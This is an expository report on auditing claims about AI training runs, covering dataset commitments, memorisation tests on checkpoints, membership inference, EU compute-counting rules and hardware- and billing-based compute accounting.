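- If the trainer runs extra steps, the device will count more exchanges than the record contains.
- If the trainer uses α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs will expose it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). For twice the data, seven checks give a 99% chance. For 10% more, it takes 49.

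Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing only the compute bound would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Compute is cheaper to check than data because a trainer has to hide a lot of compute to gain anything.

The counter still excludes any undisclosed compute used to produce the starting weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues defer proof of those weights' origin to a later upgrade. Until then, the auditor would again need the weights to come from a public seed.

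### What the auditor still learns

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that an outsider could infer only the model's number of layers and approximate scale. In their formal description, however, other details are also public, including the number of steps, the training schedule, the size of the proofs and which positions the auditor checked.

The FLOP total reveals even more, because the design makes it public at every proved step. An auditor can use two totals to work out exactly how many FLOPs a step takes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so anyone who knows the model size or the batch size can then estimate the other. The trainer could avoid this by committing to the total and proving only that it is below the bound.

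To protect the traffic hashes against guessing, the design adds a secret key that the recording device and the trainer have but the auditor doesn't. This is hard to reconcile with the auditor owning the device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't settled who should hold the key or what happens if the device and the trainer collude.

### Runs that the proposal does not cover

The design is for dense pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text and uses all its weights for every token. It also assumes that the auditor can watch every link between servers. A run spread over several data centres may use links that belong to different companies, and the proposal doesn't yet include a method for combining their records.

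The recording device cannot capture traffic inside a server. Eight GPUs in one server may exchange partial results for every layer over NVLink, and the auditor has only the trainer's own hashes of these results. Confidential GPUs might be able to sign a record of this traffic, but current ones lack the necessary interface and speed.

Mixture-of-experts models are a bigger omission, because many of the largest models use this design. Such a model has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2, for instance, has about a trillion parameters but uses around 32 billion for any one token. The trainer would have to commit to the choice of experts for every token and prove that each choice was correct, including when two experts have equal scores. The computation needed for a proof would depend mainly on the experts in use, not on the full parameter count.

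Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models after pre-training, breaks the assumption of a fixed dataset. The model writes answers during the run and learns from the score each one receives. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds used to generate the answers, so that the trainer can later prove that the model wrote the answers. They recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can score an answer. When the scores come from another trained model, the auditor also needs a record of how that model was trained.

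## What a claim about a dataset does and does not establish

Even if an audit shows that the trainer used exactly the files behind a published hash, the auditor still doesn't know what those files contain or whether the trainer had any right to them. If one company buys a licence for a novel and another downloads an identical copy from a pirate site, the two files have the same unsalted hash, because the licence is recorded in a contract and doesn't change the file. Whether training on the novel is lawful may also depend on the country, and whether a text is harmful can depend on what else is in the collection.

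A trainer can record each item's source and licence alongside the data, as in Akgül and colleagues' scheme, but the trainer writes those entries itself. The entries would be more convincing if publishers signed the hashes of the files they licensed. The trainer could then prove that every record has a signature from an approved publisher. This might work for books and newspapers, but most web pages have nobody to sign them.

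### Checking contents without reading everything

A trainer can support a claim about a dataset's contents by running a public filter inside a TEE. The filter might delete every document that comes from a listed website, or every document that a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) marks as a software exploit. A chain of PAL\*M attestations would link the raw collection, the filter, the filtered dataset and the model. The auditor learns that every document in the filtered dataset passed the filter, without seeing any of them.

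A claim that a dataset passed a filter is only as good as the filter. If the filter is public, anyone can test it on examples, but the trainer could also use it to rewrite forbidden documents until they pass. A filter based on web addresses also depends on the trainer to report those addresses accurately.

Other claims are about proportions. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) considers a trainer that wants to prove that the share of records with some attribute, such as being female, meets a required value. The auditor has its own dataset from the same population and uses it to build and test the attestation mechanism. An auditor could plausibly have such a dataset for medical or census records, but nobody outside a frontier developer has an independent sample of its private text.

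Zero-knowledge proofs can make such a sample unnecessary. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, Holmes, that uses them to test the distribution of training data before training starts. But a proof that 30% of the records have the label "French" does not establish that the labels are right. For ordinary text, the trainer would also have to prove that it produced the labels with an agreed classifier.

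#### What a clean sample shows

In the simplest method, the trainer commits to the dataset, the auditor picks n records at random, and the trainer reveals them with their Merkle proofs. A public classifier then checks each record.

If a share f of records is forbidden, a random sample of n records contains none of them with probability (1 − f)^n. This probability is 5% when f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if the classifier flags nothing in the sample, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the forbidden share is below about 3/n.

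If the auditor examines 10,000 records, the bound is 0.03%. Llama 3.1 405B's training data would make 15.6 billion records of 1,000 tokens each, and 0.03% of them could hold about 47,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. To lower the bound to 100 books, the auditor would have to examine about 4.7 million records.

The bound also assumes that the classifier catches every forbidden record. If it catches only 60% of them, the bound rises to 5/n. If it also wrongly flags one permitted record in a thousand, it will flag about ten in a clean sample of 10,000, and somebody has to read those ten before the auditor can treat the sample as clean.

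Opening millions of records would reveal a lot of private text. The classifier could instead run in a TEE, or on a cluster that both sides trust, and release only the number of flagged records. The auditor should also sample from the sequence of records used in training, not from the list of files. Otherwise a trainer could include a forbidden collection once in the dataset but train on it fifty times, and the sample would understate its share of the training data.

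### Why "not used" is harder

Now suppose a novelist wants to know that a model did not learn from her book. The auditor searches the whole committed dataset and doesn't find it. The book could still have reached the model in several ways:

| Route | Does a complete chain from random weights exclude it? |
|---|---|
| The starting weights came from a model that had read the book | Yes |
| The trainer left out an earlier phase of the run | Yes |
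| The dataset contains a paraphrase or translation | No |
| The dataset contains text by another model that had read the book | Only if the chain also covers that other model |

A complete chain here means evidence for every training step, from initial weights generated from a public seed to the finished model. Each step must use only committed data. Replaying only a sample of steps gives a weaker chain.

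Any search for exact text, including the exclusion queries in Training Witnesses, will miss paraphrases. The auditor could search for similar meaning instead, but would then need a rule for how similar is too similar. A developer who honestly excluded a novel from the dataset may well have included reviews, plot summaries and quotations from it.

Synthetic text is even harder to audit, because the auditor would also have to audit the model that wrote it, and perhaps the model that wrote some of that model's training data. If the text came from a competitor's service, the trainer has no records of how that model was trained. Chan and colleagues list model-generated data as a potential problem for their public data trust, and cite evidence that synthetic text can provide much of the benefit of human text in pre-training.

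With a data trust, the claim could take a form that is easier to prove. A developer that promises to use only the trust's data can prove that every record it used is on the trust's list. The auditor then has to check only the records that were used, and those can include a paraphrase only if the trust collected it. However, the developer has to give up all other data, including its own.

### Looking for the data in the checkpoints

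Everything so far depends on evidence about the run. An auditor can also question the model, since training leaves traces in the weights. Choi and colleagues use these traces to check a trainer's account of a whole run. Their test relies on an effect that, to their knowledge, nobody had described before: a language model is briefly better at predicting the texts it has just seen. They measure this with

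M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d,

where d is a training text, W is a checkpoint, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The held-out texts come from the same dataset, but the trainer doesn't train on them. If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, M is 0.2.

The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. On average, M for each segment of the data was highest at the checkpoint right after training on that segment, then slowly declined. The same pattern appeared in checkpoints of the Pythia models, which are published with their exact data order, and it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. The pattern seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

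An auditor can therefore check whether each checkpoint "remembers" the data that the trainer says came just before it. Testing 1% of the data would cost about 1.3% of the original training compute. In the experiments this exposed two forgeries:

- **Gluing.** The trainer joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide what the second model learned earlier. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the data before it.
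- **Interpolation.** The trainer hides the jump by inventing checkpoints between the two models. The loss on held-out texts can look perfectly smooth, but the invented checkpoints don't remember the right data.

#### Finding data the trainer skipped

The test can also put an upper bound on how much declared data the trainer left out. For each text, the auditor calculates how much M rose during the segment. By definition, 10% of held-out texts fall in the bottom tenth of the held-out scores. Declared texts that the trainer skipped should fall there at the same rate, while few of the texts the model trained on should. If the trainer skipped half the declared texts, at least 5% of all declared texts would fall in the bottom tenth.

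Examples the trainer skipped should have memorization scores like those of held-out data, so about a tenth of them should fall in the bottom tenth of held-out scores. If only 1% of a segment's examples fall in that range, the trainer skipped at most about 10% of the segment. Choi and colleagues found this limit surprisingly tight for honest segments, and the test could distinguish them from segments with as little as 5% of the data missing. A high result doesn't prove cheating, but an auditor can use it to choose which segment to replay.

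#### Fixing the order in advance

A trainer could try to find a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r ),

where H is a hash function, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses so that it can run several experiments. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document gives a completely different order, which won't match the memories in the checkpoints. The trainer also can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the documents before it knows what the weights will be when the model reads them.

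The method needs a dataset that exists before training, so it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

#### The data nobody declared

The memorisation test misses added data, a large gap that Liu and Sharma also found in their comparison. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text from the same source to a segment, or 5% of computer code, the test did not detect the addition. The weights did change more than usual in that segment, and a replay revealed the addition. But a trainer could skip some declared data to keep the change in the weights normal, or add only a little data in a few places.

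Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The test can check with fairly little compute that the trainer used the data it declared, but it is therefore little use for showing that the trainer used no other data.

### Reading the order from the finished model

The traces last longer than Choi and colleagues' experiments might suggest. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a finished model still predicts texts from late in its training slightly better than texts from early on. They used this finding to build a test that helps developers prove someone copied their model, but the same test can check a claim about training data.

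The tester takes a random sample of training texts, measures the likelihood the model assigns to each one, and calculates the rank correlation between these likelihoods and the order in which the texts appeared in training. If the developer shuffled its data, a model from an unrelated run should show no correlation except by chance. The tester can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least this strong. Subtracting another model's likelihoods, to allow for texts that are easy for any model to predict, reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

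The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples make them easy to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of 10^−8 or less for all but six. The documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, describes it as trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but their test strongly suggests, with a p-value of 10^−60, that the developers used the version with duplicates.

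The test suits a private audit because the auditor doesn't need the model's weights. It can work even if the model returns only text, not probabilities. The auditor needs training texts and their order, but Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of this, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles in the training data.

An audit also needs a precaution that is unnecessary in the original setting, where a developer accusing a copycat fixed its data order before the copy existed. A trainer under audit supplies both the model and the order, so it could sort the texts by the likelihood the finished model assigns them and declare that order. The auditor should therefore insist on an order that was public before training or that follows from a seed like Choi and colleagues'. The trainer could still try many seeds, but the lowest p-value it could expect by luck,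 even from a billion billion attempts, is about 10^−18.

The signal fades with further training. For one OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10^−4. Like the checkpoint test, the test can't reveal texts the trainer never declared.

### Testing for a single book

A novelist could test whether a model was trained on her book by using membership inference, a statistical test usually based on how well the model predicts the text. Such a test needs a very low false-positive rate to be useful as evidence. Suppose someone tests a million books, of which the model trained on 500. A test that flags 10% of those 500 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will flag about 1,050 books, and 95% of those flags will be false.

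Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that membership inference tests should be judged by how many members of the training set they find at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did badly by this standard. Their own test was ten times as powerful as earlier ones at low false-positive rates.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that nobody can measure the false-positive rate for a large commercial model. This rate is the chance that the test would wrongly flag a model trained without the book. Measuring it would mean training such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and couldn't afford the training anyway.

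Researchers have tried several substitutes. They can run the test on texts written after the model was trained, but those texts differ in other ways, so the test may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones. They can choose newer texts that more closely resemble the old ones, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the test then has little power. An author can compare a published book with its unpublished drafts, but other people quote and discuss the published book, so the model may recognise its wording without having been trained on the book itself.

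Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that even in the laboratory, membership inference tests often mistake items that closely resemble a training item for the item itself. A developer could cite this finding in court to discredit an auditor.

In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) present a wrapper for existing tests that they say guarantees a limit on the expected share of accusations that are false. This would address the 95% problem in the example above. But a judge can't infer how reliable a single accusation is from a limit on the average over many. If the guarantee relies on comparison texts that differ from the disputed ones, Zhang and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

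#### Evidence that does work

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first uses canaries, random strings that an author plants in a text before publishing it. A newspaper might add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it ranks all billion possible numbers by how likely the model finds them. If it makes an accusation only when the real number is among the top 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most

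1,000 / 1,000,000,000,

or one in a million. The newspaper doesn't have to know anything about the model's other data, because it chose the number at random itself. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a text or image, work on a similar principle. Both help only with works whose owners prepared them in advance, and a trainer might remove the numbers when cleaning its data.

The third kind of proof is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which would almost never happen by chance. In an audit, this could directly contradict a trainer's declaration, provided the passage isn't quoted anywhere in the declared data. Failing to extract a passage shows very little, because a model can learn from a book without being able to reproduce it.

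An auditor with a committed dataset can use a Merkle proof to show that a book was in it, so these tests aren't needed for that. They are most useful for catching a trainer whose declaration is false.

### Asking questions after the run

An auditor may think of a new question years after training, perhaps because a model has given a bad answer. Lycklama and colleagues built a system called Arc for such cases. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly process data split into random-looking pieces, so that no computer has access to the whole.

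Suppose three banks train a model together to assess loans. When a customer gets a decision, she also gets a receipt of about 720 bytes, which contains commitments to the training data, the model, her application and the decision. If she later requests an audit, the banks have to enter their data again, and Arc checks it against the receipt. Arc can then calculate, for example, which bank's data contributed most to her rejection. If a bank enters different data, the computers running the audit can identify that bank.

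To check the data quickly, Arc treats it as the coefficients of a polynomial. For example, the data (3, 1, 4) becomes 3B + B² + 4B³, which equals 42 at B = 2. If a bank changes the 1 to a 2, the result is 46. Arc evaluates the polynomial at a random point in a very large field, so different data would almost never give the same value, and it adds a random number to hide the value.

The largest test was on a language model with 85 million parameters and 2,500 training examples. The secret joint training would take an estimated 5.4 days, and Arc's checks would add 11 minutes, compared with 1.1 days for checks based on an ordinary hash function. Checking the commitments therefore adds little time, but the secret joint training is far too slow for a frontier model. Arc can also work with ordinary training, but then a separate proof is needed that the trainer did it correctly.

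Some questions about training data are expensive to answer however the trainer stores the data. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) considers what a model would have predicted if some of its data had been missing. A developer might use the answer to score data suppliers and pay them by score, and could then save money by halving every score. In the paper's method, the auditor can catch this by retraining the model a number of times proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. That number doesn't grow with the dataset, which is an improvement, since one earlier study trained three million small image models to estimate such scores. But a hundred retrainings of a model that cost $53 million to train would cost $5.3 billion.

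#### What the answers give away

Every answer also reveals something about the data. Arc limits this by accepting only questions that concern decisions the model actually made and use calculations from an agreed list.

Questions about membership need similar limits, especially questions about short passages. Suppose anyone can check whether a passage of L tokens is in the data. Someone who knows L − 1 consecutive tokens of a private document can try every possible next token until the answer is yes, then move along by one token and repeat. With the 100,288-token vocabulary of Liu and Sharma's largest test models, recovering a document of 100,000 tokens would take at most about ten billion tries. If the trainer has published the hashes of all the passages, a computer that checks ten million guesses a second would need less than 20 minutes. A stronger hash function wouldn't prevent this.

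A trainer could answer only about whole works, or give only totals. An authors' society might submit a list of 10,000 books and learn how many were in the dataset. But if it resubmits the list without one book, the difference between the totals reveals whether that book was in the dataset. The trainer could add a little random noise to each total, or accept only one list from each society, though two societies could still compare their answers. When the records are about people, even one answer may reveal too much. For example, confirming that someone is in a dataset of cancer patients reveals that they had cancer.

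### Inspection in copyright cases

Copyright owners already have a less technical way to check a developer's training data: they can sue. Zhang and colleagues mention lawsuits such as Getty Images against Stability AI and the New York Times against OpenAI. In such a case, a court can order the developer to let the other side's experts search its training data, under a protective order that limits what they may copy or share with their client.

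Experts who inspect training data in a legal dispute can read the text, so they can recognise a paraphrase or check a file against its licence. They also see some of the developer's secrets, which are protected by the threat of legal penalties rather than by cryptography. The inspection is slow and expensive, and it usually covers only the disputed works.

The experts can search only the data the developer hands over, and they may have no independent evidence that the model was trained on it. A salted hash of the data, published when training began, would help a great deal and take the developer almost no effort. The search could also run in a TEE that shows the experts only the matching passages.

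But a court can also demand emails, purchase records and download logs, and question employees under oath. This evidence can reveal a dataset that the developer left out of its training records, which no test of the committed data can do.

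## Counting the compute of a declared run

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations used to produce a model's weights. A claim about compute looks simpler than a claim about data because it is a single number. Developers estimate that number either from the model's design or from the chips they used.

### Two formulas

The estimate from the design is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so the total is six. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

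6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate from the hardware is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds and H the chip's peak rate. U is the utilisation, the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, give the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 16,384 of them perform about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and need about 68 days for the Llama run. (The 67 days in earlier examples come from rounding each chip's rate up to 4 × 10^14.)

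An auditor can count chips and days fairly easily, but utilisation is harder to establish, and any error in it carries straight through to the result:

| Utilisation | Compute of 16,384 H100s in 68 days |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

At 10% utilisation, the same chips would stay just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Low utilisation occurs in practice. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found an average of about 20% for training on a group of large internal clusters, where 35–50% would count as healthy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training but 18% once the average includes the slow periods after restarts. Applying the 21% figure to the whole run would overstate its compute by about 17%.

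The assumed utilisation can determine whether a model's estimated compute exceeds a threshold. To justify the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission estimated the compute of several small models, including an image generator that took 200,000 GPU-hours. It assumed 50% utilisation and got slightly more than 10^23 FLOP. At 45%, the estimate would have fallen below the threshold.

The hardware formula and the design formula aren't always independent. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines the usual measure of utilisation, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), as the tokens processed per second times the operations needed per token, divided by the chip's peak rate. A trainer who puts this figure into the hardware formula gets the design estimate back. The hardware formula is a cross-check only if utilisation is measured on the chips.

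#### Long texts

The rule of six leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which grows with the length of the text. For training, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) adds

12 × layers × heads × numbers per head × text length

operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 attention heads of 128 numbers each, so texts of 8,192 tokens add about 8% to the count. Texts of 131,072 tokens would more than double it. Software that skips the comparisons with later tokens does about half of this extra work.

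The Commission's guidelines offer the rule of six for models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Almost every model meets that condition, since even for a text of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth of the length is only about 11,000. The Commission probably meant to compare a twelfth of the text length with the model's width, which is 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B.

### What goes into the count

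Two honest people can count the compute of the same run and get very different totals, so the trainer and the auditor have to agree on the counting rules before a chip or a program can attest to a total. The European Commission's guidelines settle most of these rules for Europe. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The European Commission's official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different dates for them, both in 2026, but describes the same 10^23 threshold and mentions no change to the counting rules.

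For the 10^23 threshold, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For 10^25, developers should in general count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities:

| Compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers | Yes, equally |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |
| Experiments that only taught the developers something | No |
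| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private, including discarded texts | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a reward model, or a larger model from which this one learns | No |
| Training the weights that the run started from or merged | Yes |

An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Switching to 8-bit training therefore saves a trainer money, but it doesn't lower the operation count under the Commission's rule. The trainer must use the peak rate for the chosen precision in the hardware formula, or the result will be off by about a factor of two.

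**Recomputed activations.** Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass also needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many trainers discard some and recalculate them. Recalculating all of them means a second forward pass, which raises the work done from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The run's compute count excludes this extra work.

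If a run crashes and returns to its last checkpoint, the chips repeat the lost steps. The guidelines don't cover this case. Under the general rule, the lost steps probably shouldn't count because they didn't shape the final weights, but the chips still performed them and the cloud company charged for them.

**Sparse models.** The rule of six applies to dense models, and the guidelines don't give a formula for mixture-of-experts models. Suppose a model the size of Kimi K2 trains on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B. Counting all trillion parameters gives 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but counting only the 32 billion active for each token gives 3.0 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Counting active parameters is the sensible choice because the guidelines' more general formula counts the operations performed, and unused experts perform none. *CCL-Bench 1.0* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* also use active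 parameters.

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even for samples the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates ten trillion tokens and the developer keeps one trillion, generating them takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. On a literal reading of the guidelines, the developer could exclude this compute from its count by publishing the trillion tokens it kept.

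**Reinforcement learning.** Rollouts, the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, are also text written by a model for training. The guidelines don't name them, but the rule for private synthetic data seems to cover them, including those the developer discards. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on one answer in ten, writing accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model but don't address the compute used to score answers with it.

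A company that modifies another developer's model doesn't automatically take on that developer's duties. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean fine-tuning on about 5.2 trillion tokens. For companies that don't know how much compute the original took, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fixed substitutes of a third of 10^25 FLOP for high-impact models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. It also notes that few modifications are likely to reach the limit.

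A developer that reports just under 10^25 FLOP could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 and still be within the 30% error margin. The guidelines ask for the developer's best judgement, so deliberately choosing a low estimate would break the rules, but this would be hard to prove. The developer must also document its assumptions, so an auditor can at least check those.

### Evidence for the count

Once the rules are fixed, an auditor needs evidence for the numbers that go into them. This evidence comes from four main sources, none of which can reveal a run on undeclared chips.

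| Evidence | Who could falsify it | Direction | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula applied to an attested configuration | The trainer, by hiding earlier training or extra work in secret code | Too low | The model's size and the amount of data, unless the program releases only a bound |
| Hardware counters | Whoever controls the chip's firmware | Usually too low | How hard the chips worked, and when |
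| Signed receipts from chips | Anyone who extracts a signing key, or a trainer who disguises earlier results as data | Too low | Each chip's contribution, or only a bound |
| Cloud billing records | The cloud company, or a trainer who spreads the work over several companies | Too low, or too high if the company overcharges | The number and type of chips and the time, but little about the model |

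#### A formula and an attested configuration

A TEE can attest to the model's design, the batch size and the number of steps. A public program can then calculate the total compute from these and release only the statement that it is below 10^25 FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly keep a running total inside a zero-knowledge proof.

The formula has to fit the model, though, and even honest trainers get this wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs whose software reported 54% utilisation, while the chips' counters showed 26%. The software had miscounted the operations in a part of the model that compresses its intermediate results. An audit based on that formula would have overstated the job's compute by more than a factor of two, and a dishonest trainer could choose a formula that undercounts. The auditor should therefore calculate the operations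 from the attested design rather than accept the trainer's formula.

#### Hardware counters

NVIDIA's GPUs measure the share of clock cycles in which their tensor cores, the circuits for matrix multiplication, are busy. Pedersen and colleagues calculate utilisation by multiplying this share by the chip's current clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the tensor cores are busy half the time and the clock runs at 80% of full speed, utilisation is 40%. The method needs no changes to the training software.

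In controlled tests, the counter-based estimate of utilisation came within two percentage points of the correct figure after a correction for padding. The software pads matrices with zeros to fit the chip's fixed block sizes, which adds 2–3% to the work on average for large, well-aligned matrices. At 40% utilisation, a two-point error changes the compute total by 5%, which is well within the Commission's margin. Agreement was looser across 608 real training jobs, with a correlation of 0.78 between the counters and the jobs' own figures, partly because some of the jobs' figures were wrong.

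Counters include recomputed activations, lost steps and evaluations, so an honest trainer's reading will usually be higher than the Commission's count. They also don't distinguish between number formats, so a trainer who used 8-bit numbers but claimed to have used 16-bit ones would halve its apparent compute.

Deliberate tampering is a bigger concern. Ansari points out that software can access the existing counters through the chip's firmware, and that NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Of three designs for metering compute on a chip, Ansari considers using these counters the cheapest and the least resistant to cheating. It might be adequate for a cooperative cloud company, but it is hardly adequate for a trainer who owns the machines.

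#### Billing records

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used, for how many hours, how they were connected and how much power they drew. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now.

The records set an upper limit on compute even though they don't show utilisation. Even at its full 16-bit rate, an H100 would need 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, or 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. A customer who rented fewer than 1.4 million hours can't have crossed the threshold on those chips. This check would clear most small developers without any inspection of their data or code. It is little help with large ones, because a cluster of 16,384 chips uses 2.8 million chip-hours in about a week.

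Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. A customer could still divide its work among several companies so that none of them sees the total. A developer with its own data centre would keep these records itself.

### Splitting a run, and counting work twice

Counters and bills show how much work the chips did, but not which model it was for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for running finished models and 20% for training, when it is using the whole data centre for one training run.

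A developer could also present one long run as several unrelated runs, each below the EU's threshold, by starting each later run from the previous run's final weights.

Receipts can prevent this if each one records the checkpoints before and after a stretch of training, as well as the operations in between. The second run's receipt then contains the hash of the weights that the first run produced, so the auditor knows to add the two totals. The chain of receipts has to begin with weights generated from a public seed, or with a receipt for whatever else the trainer started from.

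Adding up receipts can make the total too high, which would be unfair to honest developers. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, fine-tunes two copies of it with 10^24 FLOP each, and merges the copies by averaging their weights. Each copy took 7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so adding the two gives 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But that sum counts the base model twice, and the true figure is 8 × 10^24. Because both chains lead back to the same checkpoint, the auditor can tell that the copies share a base model and count it once.

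*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* applies the same idea to individual chips while a run is in progress. The guarantee processor beside each AI chip does the bookkeeping:

1. The chip restarts with empty memory. Its processor creates a new session number and sets its operation counter to zero.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
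3. The receiving processor adds any chips that are new to its own list. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
4. When data leave the cluster, the list goes with them in a signed certificate. The total is the sum of its entries.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With a separate entry for each chip, A's list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

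The list is small enough to be practical, at about 30 megabytes for a million chips, compared with the gigabytes of data the chips exchange. It would reveal the cluster's size and how the work was distributed, but the auditor doesn't have to see it, because the processors in Petrie and colleagues' design can release an upper bound instead.

The list doesn't quite match the Commission's rules. It can overstate the total because it includes everything a chip did since its last restart, even evaluations. It can also miss work that counts. If a chip generates synthetic texts, rejects them all and sends nothing to other chips, its work never appears on another chip's list, although the Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded texts.

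A trainer could also bring in the results of earlier training disguised as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor could hash all data that enters the cluster, and an auditor would later confirm that they had inspected it and found that people, not a model, had produced it. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation of their origin, as long as the processor tracks the total.

Alternatively, the rules could require outside data to be several months old, with a hash on a public blockchain as proof of its age. If chips stopped after 10^26 FLOP and the delay was three months, reaching 10^27 by passing weights from one run to the next would take about 30 months. But the delay would also stop an honest developer from training on last week's news or its users' latest conversations, unless an auditor had inspected that data first.

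## Finding compute that was not declared

Receipts, replays and zero-knowledge proofs apply only to runs that the trainer declares. To rule out an undeclared run, whether on other chips or on the same chips between declared jobs, the auditor needs compute accounting, which means determining what each chip was doing.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and the auditor examines 30 days of use, or 300,000 chip-days. The company declares a training run, some experiments and a chat service, which together account for 276,000 chip-days, or 92%. The missing 24,000 chip-days equal 800 chips running all month. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the Llama example, those chips could perform about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, its 2022 language model, and eight times the EU's lower threshold. If the gap stayed at 8% for a year,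 it would total 10^25 FLOP.

The gap may have an innocent explanation, because chips break down, wait for data or stand idle between jobs. The 92% could also be inflated. If the trainer declares a run at 20% utilisation when its software can reach 40%, half of the declared chip time may have gone to something else. Low utilisation doesn't prove this, because it is also common in honestly declared runs.

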